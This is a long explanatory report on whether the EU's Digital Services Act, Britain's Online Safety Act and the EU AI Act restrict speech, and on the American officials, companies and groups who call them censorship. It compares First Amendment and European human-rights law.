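# Free-speech arguments as American pressure on European and British platform and AI rules

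## What do the rules require, and how do American and European speech rights differ?

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 and Britain's Online Safety Act (OSA) of 2023 set rules for how online services must handle illegal and harmful material. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates artificial intelligence systems and the companies that make them. Many of the largest firms under these laws are American, and American officials, companies and litigants have objected that the laws censor Americans or American firms. *Does the EU's Digital Services Act Violate Freedom of Speech?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, who called the DSA "incompatible with America's free speech tradition".

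The free-speech argument differs from the complaint that the laws cost too much or hold back American business, though the same people often make both. It is based on an American understanding of speech rights, while the laws are based on a European one.

### Speech rights in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, in force since 1791, forbids Congress to pass laws "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". The Supreme Court applies the same bar, strictly, to state and local governments. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts presume the law invalid, and the government can usually save it only by proving that it serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than that interest requires. The First Amendment does not protect some kinds of speech, including true threats, defamation, fraud, obscenity and child sexual abuse material,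 but it does protect hate speech as such. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), it protects even a call for violence, unless the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. CSIS traces this strictness to a distrust of government and to the idea, found in judicial opinions of 1919 and 1927, that the cure for harmful speech is more speech.

The First Amendment restrains only governments. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Manhattan Community Access Corporation v. Halleck* describes a 2019 case in which a film producer sued the private company that ran Manhattan's public-access television channels because it had refused to air a documentary critical of the station. A sharply divided Supreme Court ruled that the company was not part of the state, so the First Amendment did not bind it. Facebook is also a private company, so someone whose post it deletes is in much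 the same position.

The First Amendment also does not bind foreign governments. As CSIS points out, the DSA cannot be unconstitutional in the United States because it is an EU regulation. An American who accuses the EU of violating the First Amendment is therefore either speaking loosely or making a narrower claim about events inside the United States, for instance that an American court should refuse to enforce a foreign order.

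Platforms have speech rights of their own. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside two appeals-court judgments on Texas and Florida laws that limited content moderation. The Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) explains that it did so because neither court had examined the full range of the laws' applications. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion added that the First Amendment protects platforms to the extent that they "create expressive products". Kosseff reads this as reaffirming the Court's hands-off approach to online speech, but McBrien (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, thinks the protection covers little more than a platform's enforcement of its own content guidelines.

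In 1996 Congress gave platforms further protection through Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. If a user defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook. Section 230 also protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable. The immunity has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property, and a service can lose it through its own conduct. McNamee (2026), writing for EU DisinfoLab, which studies disinformation, gives the example of a website for finding flatmates. The site kept its immunity when users typed discriminatory wishes into an open text box, but lost it for a search tool whose design led to discrimination.

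McNamee compares this to the liability of a large platform in Europe that fails to reduce the risks it creates. The comparison seems loose because the American site lost its immunity for helping to produce allegedly unlawful content, whereas the European duty can also apply to lawful content.

### Speech rights in Europe

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty, protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information and ideas. Under its second paragraph, this freedom carries "duties and responsibilities". Governments may restrict it by measures that have a basis in law and are "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several listed aims, including national security, the prevention of crime, and the protection of other people's reputation or rights. The Convention binds every EU member state, and it still binds Britain after its departure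 from the EU.

The EU has a parallel text, the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 11 protects freedom of expression and information against EU institutions, and against member states when they apply EU law. Article 52 allows limits that are set out in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and are necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim.

A European court applies these conditions in order. Once it finds that a measure interferes with speech, it checks whether a clear enough law authorises the measure and whether the measure serves a permitted aim. It then applies the proportionality test, weighing the harm to the speaker against the good the restriction does and considering whether a milder measure would have been enough. This last step decides most disputes.

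The EU's legislators did the same kind of analysis in 2026, when they banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Recital 14 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, acknowledges that the bans interfere with freedom of expression but defends them as protecting dignity, privacy and children. The ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people and exempts images made with consent. Makers of systems not intended for such images need only take "reasonable and adequate" precautions. A court could disagree with the legislators' assessment of their own law, but it shows the form of the reasoning. An American court reviewing a content-based law also looks at its aims and tailoring, but the starting presumption and how much the government must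 prove are different.

Suppose someone writes on Facebook that the Holocaust never happened. In the United States, no government may punish the writer for the false claim alone, and Section 230 protects Facebook if it leaves the post up. Facebook may still delete the post, and in 2020 it banned Holocaust denial under its own rules. In Germany, the writer may have committed a crime. Under Section 130 of the German Criminal Code, publicly denying the Nazi genocide in a manner likely to disturb the public peace carries a sentence of up to five years in prison.

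The European Court of Human Rights has accepted punishment for Holocaust denial. In *Pastörs v. Germany* (2019), it rejected the complaint of a regional politician whom German courts had convicted over a speech denying the Holocaust. But in *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), it ruled that Switzerland had violated Article 10 by convicting a Turkish politician who denied that the mass killing of Armenians in 1915 was genocide. National laws also differ within Europe. Britain has no specific offence of Holocaust denial, though prosecutors there can sometimes charge someone who posts it with other offences.

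Despite these legal differences, broad indices do not show that Europeans are less free to speak than Americans. The Global Expression Report 2025, which CSIS cites, scores the United States at 85 out of 100, with France, Germany and Italy at similar levels and the Nordic EU members above 90. CSIS warns that the method is open to debate. Such an index also measures many things besides the treatment of hateful posts, so it does not settle whether German law is right about this one.

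### The Digital Services Act

Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) ties "illegal content" to whatever is already illegal under EU law, or under national law compatible with it, so the DSA has no list of forbidden opinions of its own. Its examples include terrorist content, illegal hate speech, counterfeit goods and the unlawful sale of live animals. The Holocaust post is thus illegal content in Germany because of the German Criminal Code, and the DSA governs how it is then handled.

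Anyone may notify Facebook of the post. Under Article 16 the company must provide an easy way to do so and decide on the notice diligently and without arbitrariness. Notices from "trusted flaggers", expert organisations that national regulators approve, take priority. If Facebook removes or restricts the post, Article 17 requires it to tell the writer why. The writer can then appeal to Facebook, take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, or sue. A person who sent a notice can also challenge a refusal to act on it.

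This procedure rests on a liability rule that McNamee traces through the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 to Section 230 in American law. A European host, like an American one, is not liable for illegal posts it does not know about. But the European host must act quickly once it knows, and a sufficiently precise notice can give it that knowledge. In the United States, a notice does not change the host's liability for most claims.

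American critics worry that companies may delete too much under these rules, because a company may face liability for wrongly keeping a post but usually loses little by wrongly deleting one. CSIS connects this worry with the DSA's large fines. Those fines punish breaches of the DSA's own duties, such as failure to run a proper notice system, so a single misjudged post would more plausibly lead to a claim under national law. Companies still have an incentive to over-remove, and the duties to give reasons and hear appeals only partly offset it, since many users never appeal.

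McNamee, who defends the European approach, argues that European law gives users more protection against platforms. American companies have a constitutional right to delete what they dislike, and Americans have no general right to an explanation, though Texas tried to require one in a law at issue in *Moody*. Article 14 of the DSA requires companies to respect users' fundamental rights when they enforce their own terms. This is a fair point, but it doesn't answer someone who mainly fears the state rather than the platform. Much of the transatlantic disagreement depends on which of the two a person fears more.

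The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as "very large". These include Facebook, YouTube, X and Amazon's store. Articles 34 and 35 require these services to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year and to take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce them. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to freedom of expression, elections, civic debate, public security and public health.

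The free-speech argument is stronger against these duties because they reach beyond illegal content. A false claim about a vaccine may be lawful in every member state and still contribute to a risk that a platform must address. In 2024 the Commission opened an investigation of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over suspected failures to deal with deceptive advertisements, disinformation campaigns and "coordinated inauthentic behavior", such as networks of fake accounts. CSIS worries that this kind of supervision lets authorities press platforms to limit speech that is unpopular rather than unlawful. The DSA does not order the removal of any lawful post, and a platform can reduce a risk in other ways, such as changing its recommendation system or labelling advertisements. The text of the law does not show whether companies feel free to choose those options.

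Companies can bring their own speech claims under the Charter. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025), Amazon challenged the designation of its store before the General Court of the European Union, citing freedom of expression as well as property, privacy and the freedom to conduct a business. The court dismissed the challenge on 19 November 2025.

The Commission supervises the systemic-risk duties, and national regulators called Digital Services Coordinators handle much of the rest. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, matters most for American companies because many have their European headquarters in Dublin. Article 74, as reproduced in Prighter's *Implementation, cooperation, penalties and enforcement*, lets the Commission fine a very large service up to 6% of its total worldwide turnover in the previous year for intentional or negligent breaches. The DSA has applied to the first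 designated services since the summer of 2023 and, according to European Sources Online, to all online intermediaries since 17 February 2024. EUR-Lex (2026) lists it as in force.

### The Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act has a similar purpose but relies more on precautions than on notices about individual posts. According to Bristows' *Scope of the Online Safety Act*, it applies to search engines, pornography sites, and services where users encounter other users' content, such as social networks and forums. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act.

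The Online Safety Act requires each user-to-user or search service in scope to assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content on it and to take proportionate measures to reduce that risk. Services must act in advance against "priority offences", which include terrorism, child sexual abuse and some forms of public-order crime. Ofcom's codes of practice describe measures that count as compliance, but a company may choose other measures if it can justify them. Section 22 requires user-to-user services to have particular regard to users' freedom of expression when they decide on safety measures. The Act became law in October 2023, and the duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025.

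Under the child-protection duties, in effect since July 2025, services that children are likely to use must protect them from material such as pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. In practice many sites must check ages, so adults may have to prove their age before seeing legal material. American law is less hostile to such checks than the rhetoric implies. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornography sites. The British duties cover more kinds of content than that ruling did.

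Ofcom can also issue a formal notice demanding information from a company, such as its risk assessment. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, says failure to comply can bring fines and criminal charges, with up to two years in prison. Senior managers may be personally liable in some circumstances, according to Latham & Watkins' *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. In disputes with small American sites, these notices have mattered more than any order about a particular post.

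Schedule 13 to the *Online Safety Act 2023* sets the maximum fine at £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The maximum for a small forum is therefore £18 million, however little it earns. For a company that shares liability with its corporate group, the calculation uses the group's revenue. Ofcom must keep each penalty proportionate to the failure, so the maximum is a poor guide to the size of a typical fine.

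Parliament and Ofcom both extended the regime in 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) describes a new duty to take down intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report. The United States adopted a 48-hour rule for such images in its Take It Down Act of 2025. The British legislation also let ministers extend the OSA to chatbots that had fallen outside it, which raises the separate question of whether an AI system's output counts as speech. The *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* inserted a new section 214A, which allows ministers to restrict children's access to whole services or particular features. In June the government announced a social media ban for under-16s in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026). In November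 Ofcom introduced stricter rules on child sexual abuse material in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026).

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is mainly a product-safety law that imposes heavier duties on riskier uses of AI. It bans the riskiest practices, such as social scoring and manipulation that causes significant harm. Makers of systems for "high-risk" uses, in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, though the 2026 amendments postponed these duties. Makers of some other systems have only transparency duties. Chatbot makers must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, and makers of image, audio or text generators must mark the output as artificial. Most remaining uses face few rules.

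The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their makers must document the model, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy on EU copyright. Makers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Makers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice from 2025 as one way to show compliance.

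Little of this concerns opinions. The clearest restrictions on expression are the labelling rules and the new bans on systems for making non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, with a grace period until 2 August 2027 for models already on the market. The Commission has had the power to fine makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

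The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities handle most other systems. Under Article 99 of the Act, fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. The ceiling is €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and for makers of general-purpose models under Article 101. For smaller companies, Article 99 caps fines at the lower of the two amounts.

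### Reach over foreign companies

None of these laws exempts a company because it is American. The DSA applies to providers based anywhere if they offer services in the EU and have a "substantial connection" to it. Under recital 8, that connection can be an office in the EU, a significant number of users there, or signs that the service targets a member state, such as local advertising or a local currency. A website does not fall under the DSA merely because people in Europe can open it.

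Britain's test goes further. Under section 4 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a user-to-user or search service has links with the United Kingdom if it has a significant number of British users or treats them as a target market. It also has such links if people in Britain can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe its content presents a material risk of significant harm to them. An American forum with no British office, advertising or customers can fall under the Act through that last condition. According to Taylor Wessing, Ofcom estimates that about 100,000 services may be in scope, many of them American.

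The AI Act also applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. It can apply even when a company runs a system outside the EU, if people in the EU use the output.

A European government can have jurisdiction over a company without controlling what Americans read. A platform can obey German law by geo-blocking the Holocaust post, which hides it in Germany but leaves it visible in Ohio. But separate versions cost money, and users can get around the block with a virtual private network, which disguises their location. A company may find it simpler to apply the stricter rule everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this tendency the "Brussels effect" in 2012. Global firms adopt EU standards worldwide because one standard is cheaper than several, even though Brussels doesn't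 order them to. CSIS says European speech standards could be a global benchmark only in an extreme case, and grants that this may not describe current practice.

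## Who says these rules are censorship, and is speech their real concern?

The claim that European rules censor Americans grew out of a dispute about the American government. During the Covid-19 pandemic, federal officials regularly urged social media companies to act against posts the officials considered false. Critics called this jawboning, meaning informal government pressure on private companies to suppress lawful speech.

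### The American dispute over jawboning

In 2022 Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued dozens of federal officials and agencies. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), White House staff had publicly and privately pressed platforms to do more about vaccine misinformation, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had flagged examples of posts, and the FBI had talked to platforms about election claims.

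Because the First Amendment binds only governments, the plaintiffs had to show that the government was behind the platforms' decisions. A federal appeals court agreed that it was, because officials had coerced or significantly encouraged the companies. The Supreme Court reversed that judgment six to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. They needed to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before the platform suppressed a plaintiff's posts on it. Jill Hines, a healthcare activist, came closest, but Facebook had started restricting her posts before almost all of its communications with the White House and the health agency. The Court also noted that the platforms had "independent incentives to moderate content".

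The Court therefore never decided whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. Trump's Justice Department stopped defending the government's conduct and settled the case in March 2026. The resulting court order covers only the plaintiffs and a handful of agencies and lasts ten years, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026). A press release from Senator Eric Schmitt's office, *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), presents the settlement as a finding that the federal government censored protected speech. Schmitt had brought the suit as Missouri's attorney general. Lawfare, a legal publication, replies that the case never came close to establishing that. Lawfare seems right, because the administration and the plaintiffs shared the same opinion of the previous administration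 and so had little reason to contest the facts.

The European version of the argument replaces the White House with the European Commission, and it has the same difficulty proving causation. A platform that deletes a post after a regulator complains might have deleted it anyway. But White House staff had no power to fine a platform for its moderation, whereas the Commission can impose heavy fines under the DSA, and that power backs even its informal requests.

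### Breton's letter to Musk

On 12 August 2024 Thierry Breton, the commissioner then responsible for the DSA, wrote to Elon Musk, the owner of X. Musk was about to interview Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, live on the platform. According to AFP's *EU warns Musk over 'harmful content' ahead of Trump interview* (2024), Breton reminded Musk of a legal duty to stop "harmful content" spreading. Breton posted the letter on X with the comment "With great audience comes greater responsibility". The Commission was already investigating X under the DSA.

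Digital-rights groups objected as well as Trump's supporters. Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) replied to Breton in ARTICLE 19's *Commissioner Breton needs to stop politicising the Digital Services Act* (2024). They accepted that X had to assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU, but said Breton had not explained how the far-right riots he cited in Britain, outside the EU, or an interview with an American candidate created such a risk inside it. They also could not see what a platform should do in advance about a conversation that had not yet happened, other than general monitoring and excessive restrictions. Newsworthy speech, they wrote, "is not, in itself, a systemic risk". Another group of scholars and organisations was harsher, accusing Breton of an "alarming disregard for freedom of expression" in The Future of Free Speech's *Open Letter to Thierry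 Breton on The DSA’s Threats to Free Speech* (2024).

The Commission distanced itself from the letter. TFTC (2024), a bitcoin media company, quotes the Commission's statement that Breton had not agreed the timing or wording with its president, Ursula von der Leyen. Breton left the Commission that September. The interview went ahead, and the Commission did not penalise X for it. When the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, it cited transparency failures and the misleading use of blue check marks.

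The letter is still good evidence for the American complaint, because the official in charge of the DSA apparently thought its systemic-risk duties could cover a foreign politician's lawful speech, and said so publicly to a company under investigation. It is weaker evidence about the Commission as a whole, which disowned the letter and did not act on it.

### Zuckerberg and Vance

In a January 2025 video about changes to Meta's moderation, Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, promised to work with Trump, who was about to take office, against governments that were "going after American companies and pushing to censor more". He said Europe had "an ever-increasing number of laws institutionalizing censorship" and, in the same sentence, complained that these laws made it hard to build anything innovative there.

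The Commission rejected the charge, saying its laws only required large platforms to remove illegal content, according to Reuters' *We Do Not Censor Social Media, EU Says in Response to Meta*. That answer left out the systemic-risk duties, which also cover harm from lawful posts.

Meta had earlier been friendlier to the DSA. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, wrote in a 2023 post that the company had been "supportive of the objectives of the DSA" from early on. NewsBusters, a conservative outlet that dislikes both Meta's moderation and the DSA, quotes the post in *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg’s Reversal Revealed on Rogan Experience*. Verfassungsblog (2025), a site for constitutional scholarship, adds that Meta's own rules have often been stricter than the law requires, and concludes that Zuckerberg was shielding the company from accountability rather than protecting users. But Zuckerberg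 loosened some of those rules in the same announcement, so the charge of hypocrisy fits Meta's past better than its new policy.

Vice President JD Vance brought the argument into foreign policy a month later, at the Munich Security Conference. *Speech by JD Vance and Selected Reactions* (Franke, 2025) reprints the address. Vance said that the threat to Europe that worried him most was its retreat from values it shared with the United States, not Russia or China. He linked this to the jawboning dispute at home, saying that the Biden administration had "threatened and bullied social media companies to censor so-called misinformation" and that Trump's would do the opposite.

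Few of Vance's examples concerned platform rules. He cited German police raids over anti-feminist posts, a Swedish conviction over Quran burnings, the conviction of a British army veteran who had prayed silently near an abortion clinic, and Romania's annulment of a presidential election. Repealing the DSA and the Online Safety Act would change none of these, because they arose from national criminal law, rules about protest near clinics and a constitutional court's ruling. The Scottish government denied his claim that it had warned people about private prayer in their own homes. His closest reference to the DSA was a remark about "EU commissars" who planned to shut down social media during civil unrest, which seems to refer to comments Breton made during riots in France in 2023.

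Vance told the same audience that no challenge was more urgent than mass migration. American officials still link free speech to migration, and now say that European online rules stifle criticism of immigration policy in particular, Lewis (2026) reported for Reuters in *US to fund free speech initiatives in Europe, Trump official says*.

### What the objectors want

The administration wants Europe to weaken the DSA or enforce it less. *How US Officials Are Pressuring Europe Over Its Platform Regulations* (Lima-Strong and Jahangir, 2025) describes an August 2025 State Department cable that told diplomats to raise the matter with EU governments. The cable called the rules an "undue" restriction on Americans' expression, and also told diplomats to convey "the financial costs for US companies". Later that month Trump complained about trade, writing that European digital taxes and regulations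 "are all designed to harm, or discriminate against, American Technology". The administration has since backed the free-speech argument with visa bans as well as tariff threats.

Washington also has a political aim in Europe. The National Security Strategy of December 2025 welcomed the growing influence of "patriotic European parties", which in practice means parties of the nationalist right. Jackson (2026), in *Charting the Transatlantic Far Right Campaign Against Europe’s Digital Rules*, writes that the strategy also treats American technology firms as an asset for economic, military and diplomatic ends. Sarah Rogers, the under secretary of state for public diplomacy, denies that Washington is taking partisan sides, and told Congress in March 2026 that it was taking "the side of self-governance".

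The main objector in Congress is the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee, chaired by Jim Jordan. The House Judiciary Committee (2025) accuses European regulators of using the DSA against political speech that is neither harmful nor illegal, and of pressing American companies to change their rules worldwide. The committee's Democrats dispute both claims.

Large platforms want lighter duties and smaller fines, and they use speech arguments selectively. X told the EU that a penalty under the DSA would be "an unprecedented act of political censorship". But when the Commission fined Meta in April 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, which deals with competition, Meta's policy chief Joel Kaplan complained of an attempt to "handicap successful American businesses". NetChoice, a trade body that Google, Meta and X help fund, has praised Jordan's work and attacked "EU digital protectionism".

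Small American sites have a narrower aim. 4chan, an anonymous message board, sued Ofcom in an American court because it does not accept that a British regulator has any authority over it. A less strict DSA would not help such a site. Its commercial interest is also small compared with Meta's, and its objection that a site operating lawfully in the United States should not have to answer to a foreign government is easier to separate from trade policy.

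Several think tanks and campaign groups supply arguments and hold events. *Inside the far-right network targeting Europe's digital rules* (Simpere, 2026), written for a French organisation that investigates corporate power, lists the main ones. The Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank in California, published an attack on the DSA, "Make Speech Free Again", in 2025. The Heritage Foundation in Washington, which coordinated the Project 2025 plan for Trump's second term, has argued that the DSA is a means of holding back new right-wing parties. In Brussels, the Hungarian institute MCC, an ally of Viktor Orbán's government until it lost power in 2026, has published reports and held conferences against the law.

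ADF International, a conservative Christian legal group, held a symposium on the DSA in the European Parliament in May 2025. More than a hundred people signed its open letter against the law that October. The group defends Christians whom European authorities prosecute over statements about sexuality or protests against abortion, so its interest in the law has little to do with technology companies. Its British arm supported the veteran whose case Vance raised in Munich.

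### Coordination and American grants

Similar arguments can come from similar interests, so the overlap between these groups does not prove a joint plan. Jackson searched European Parliament records and other public statements for criticism of the DSA that matched the American charge of censorship. The search found nine documents bearing the names of 55 members, less than 8% of the Parliament. Most belong to the three groups furthest to the right. One, from the German party AfD, cited the House Judiciary Committee's report in a parliamentary question. Anyone can read and cite a published report, so the citation is evidence of influence more than of coordination.

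Joint events and official instructions are stronger evidence. American diplomats lobbied European governments on orders from Washington. ADF International has testified before Jim Jordan's committee. In February 2026 Patriots for Europe, the parliamentary group chaired by Jordan Bardella of France's National Rally, co-hosted a two-day meeting on "free expression" with figures from Trump's movement. Rogers has appeared with right-wing politicians and groups in several European countries. Jackson found that such contacts have become more frequent since the 2024 election.

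There is less evidence about technology companies, apart from Musk, who is at the centre of Jackson's timeline. Jackson places the rest of "Big Tech" in the background. Zuckerberg openly asked for Trump's help. DeSmog's *Trump Accused of Trying to ‘Divide and Destabilise’ Europe* reports that the heads of Meta, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, but such donations could serve many purposes. Jordan's committee obtained the companies' internal documents by subpoena, so the handover does not show that the companies were partners in its campaign.

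Funding European groups would be a more direct form of coordination. Rogers said in Budapest in February 2026 that her office's grants would "promote free speech in Western allied democracies". In July the State Department invited applications for two or three awards, worth about $4.9 million in total, through *Developing Civilizational Bonds, Democratic Resilience, and Rule of Law in Europe* (2026). The announcement condemns "overbroad and vague hate-speech laws and online content regulations", and criticises criminal defamation laws and lawsuits designed to silence critics, which press-freedom groups also oppose.

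Only part of this programme is about speech. Applicants can choose between two objectives, the second of which is to promote debate on EU integration, national sovereignty, migration and Western identity. Sample activities for this objective include research on mass migration and cultural events about European history. Recipients must be nonpartisan and treat all democratic parties fairly, and they may not try to influence an election or "attempt to reform the legislative processes of host governments". Yet the first objective lists "advocacy for reforms" against the abuse of legal systems as a suitable activity, so it is hard to tell which advocacy is permitted.

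ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported in July 2026 on at least a dozen other planned grants that would bypass the usual open bidding. One would give $5 million to the Free Speech Union, a British group that opposes "cancel culture", for work that includes advocacy against "restrictive online safety and hate speech laws". The group's founder, Toby Young, said it had neither applied for nor received any American government grant. The department dropped another planned award, $7 million for a new British American think tank called 878, after Democratic lawmakers objected. It told ProPublica that it was still considering the programmes.

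Accounts differ on who chose the recipients. Simpere writes that the administration assigned Heritage to select European think tanks. ProPublica, drawing on internal records and interviews, reports that Trump appointees at the State Department put together a list, and it names Samuel Samson, a deputy assistant secretary, as a key figure. ProPublica gives more detail and identifies its evidence, so the claim about Heritage needs further evidence.

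By August the open calls had grown to more than $7.9 million, according to The Redoubt's *Trump administration to support 'independent journalism' in Europe with anti-immigrant focus*. They included $1 million for a consortium of journalists whose key staff the State Department could approve. The department defended the project as a response to censorship and said it served American foreign policy. These accounts document plans and invitations to apply, but none reports a payment to a European group.

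American public money has also gone to groups on the other side of the dispute. Foundation for Freedom Online's *23 US-Funded Organizations Drive The EU's War on Tech Companies* counts $15.4 million in government grants to groups that it accuses of helping to enforce the DSA. The Foundation campaigns against what it considers online censorship, and "enforce" overstates the groups' role, because only the Commission and national regulators can impose penalties. Still, the use of grants in this field predates the current administration.

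### Critics of the Online Safety Act without a platform to protect

The most persistent speech objections to the British law come from civil-liberties groups. Three of them, Open Rights Group, Big Brother Watch and Index on Censorship, are based in London, and a fourth, EFF, is in San Francisco. None runs a social network, and all four were criticising the law before Trump returned to office.

The British groups first fought over early versions of the Online Safety Bill, which would have required the largest platforms to deal with material that was legal but harmful to adults. Opponents argued that the state should not press companies to suppress speech online that would be legal in the street. Ministers dropped the duty in November 2022 and kept the rules on illegal content and children. The opponents succeeded through ordinary domestic politics, with much the same objection that Americans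 now make to the DSA's systemic-risk duties.

The groups had less success on encryption. Section 121 of the Act lets Ofcom order a service to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse material, including in private messages. End-to-end encryption prevents even the company from reading those messages, so a service that uses it would have to weaken the encryption or scan each message on the user's phone before sending it. The critics regard that as surveillance of everyone to find a few offenders, and add that journalists and their sources depend on private messages to speak freely. Ministers said in 2023 that Ofcom would not use the power until suitable technology existed, but Parliament left it in the Act.

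Age checks became the main grievance after the child-protection duties took effect in July 2025. Adults who want to see restricted material may have to upload an identity document or scan their face. People may stop reading about sex, drugs or mental illness if they fear a leak will reveal what they read. Open Rights Group has asked for binding privacy standards for the companies that carry out the checks. The checks also affected material other than pornography. In the first weeks, X and Reddit restricted some posts about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine for British users who had not proved their age.

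Some volunteer-run forums shut down or blocked British visitors rather than complete the required risk assessments. Ofcom had not ordered them to do so, but a volunteer who reads about the maximum fine may not want to count on Ofcom being lenient.

The government points to the Act's duty on free expression and replies that years of self-regulation left children exposed to harmful material. Children's charities have pressed for tougher enforcement. The civil-liberties groups do not deny the harms. They mostly want Parliament to narrow the Act and protect encryption, whereas 4chan wants the Act not to apply to it at all. EFF's objection to the British age checks does not depend on which country imposes them, since it has also opposed age-verification laws in American states, including the Texas law that the Supreme Court upheld in 2025.

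### Is the free-speech argument a pretext?

David Kaye, a law professor and former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, thinks the administration does not care about speech at all. In *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters*, Kaye (2026) argues that it alleges censorship for other reasons. He says it wants to keep alive a domestic story in which platforms persecute conservatives, and to serve American companies that oppose even modest regulation. It also wants to protect European parties that, in his view, rely on hateful content and would suffer if regulators exposed how platforms amplify it.

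The companies' history supports the last of these. More than 80% of the European Parliament voted for the DSA in 2022. Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights, a network of digital-rights groups, told Simpere that large technology companies were positive about it at the time, because they already had moderation systems and the new rules did not cost much. Penfrat says the companies decide which laws to support based on cost and what is "politically opportune". Companies can change their minds once they see how regulators use a law, and the Commission opened its first formal DSA investigation only in December 2023. But Zuckerberg changed his tone two weeks before Trump's inauguration, in a message in which he asked for Trump's help.

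The administration's conduct at home is harder to reconcile with its position on Europe. In September 2025 Brendan Carr, the American communications regulator who objects to the DSA, threatened broadcasters over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, saying, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." ABC took Kimmel's programme off the air for several days. Station owners may have had their own reasons, the same difficulty on which the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lost, but the threat itself was jawboning. The Redoubt reports that the White House has also sought to strip broadcasting licences from stations that carry the president's critics.

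A similar dispute involves Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk in 2026 after it refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, alleging that the government was punishing it for its views. EFF filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) describes the Pentagon's actions as unconstitutional.

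These episodes show that the administration applies its speech principles inconsistently, but some people may still hold those principles sincerely. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican and an ally of Trump, publicly condemned Carr's threat. Strong speech rights also have support in both American parties. In 2010 Congress passed, without recorded opposition, a law against enforcing certain foreign libel judgments, and President Obama signed it. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, one of the Court's liberals, wrote the opinion.

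Objections to European law also predate Trump's second term. France's Constitutional Council struck down most of a national law on online hate in 2020 because its short deadlines for removing posts would have encouraged platforms to delete lawful ones. Kaye recalls joining some of the criticism of earlier national laws while at the UN. Members of the European Parliament were asking about censorship under the DSA in July 2024, before Trump's re-election and before Breton wrote to Musk.

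Kaye's statement that "There is no censorship" is also too broad. Breton's letter alarmed groups that support much of the DSA, and British users lost easy access to lawful posts after July 2025. Even if Meta objects to a rule because compliance is expensive, the rule may still lead it to delete lawful posts. An interested party's claim needs checking against documents and other witnesses, but the party's motive doesn't make the claim false.

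Knowing why people object to the rules helps predict what would satisfy them. In 2024 ARTICLE 19 and its partners asked the European Commission to define systemic risk more clearly and to stop using the concept to demand restrictions on particular content. The Commission could make both changes without repealing the Digital Services Act. Those changes would do little for a company that objects to fines over transparency, or for officials who want Europe's nationalist parties to gain influence.

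## Does the Digital Services Act censor speech outside Europe?

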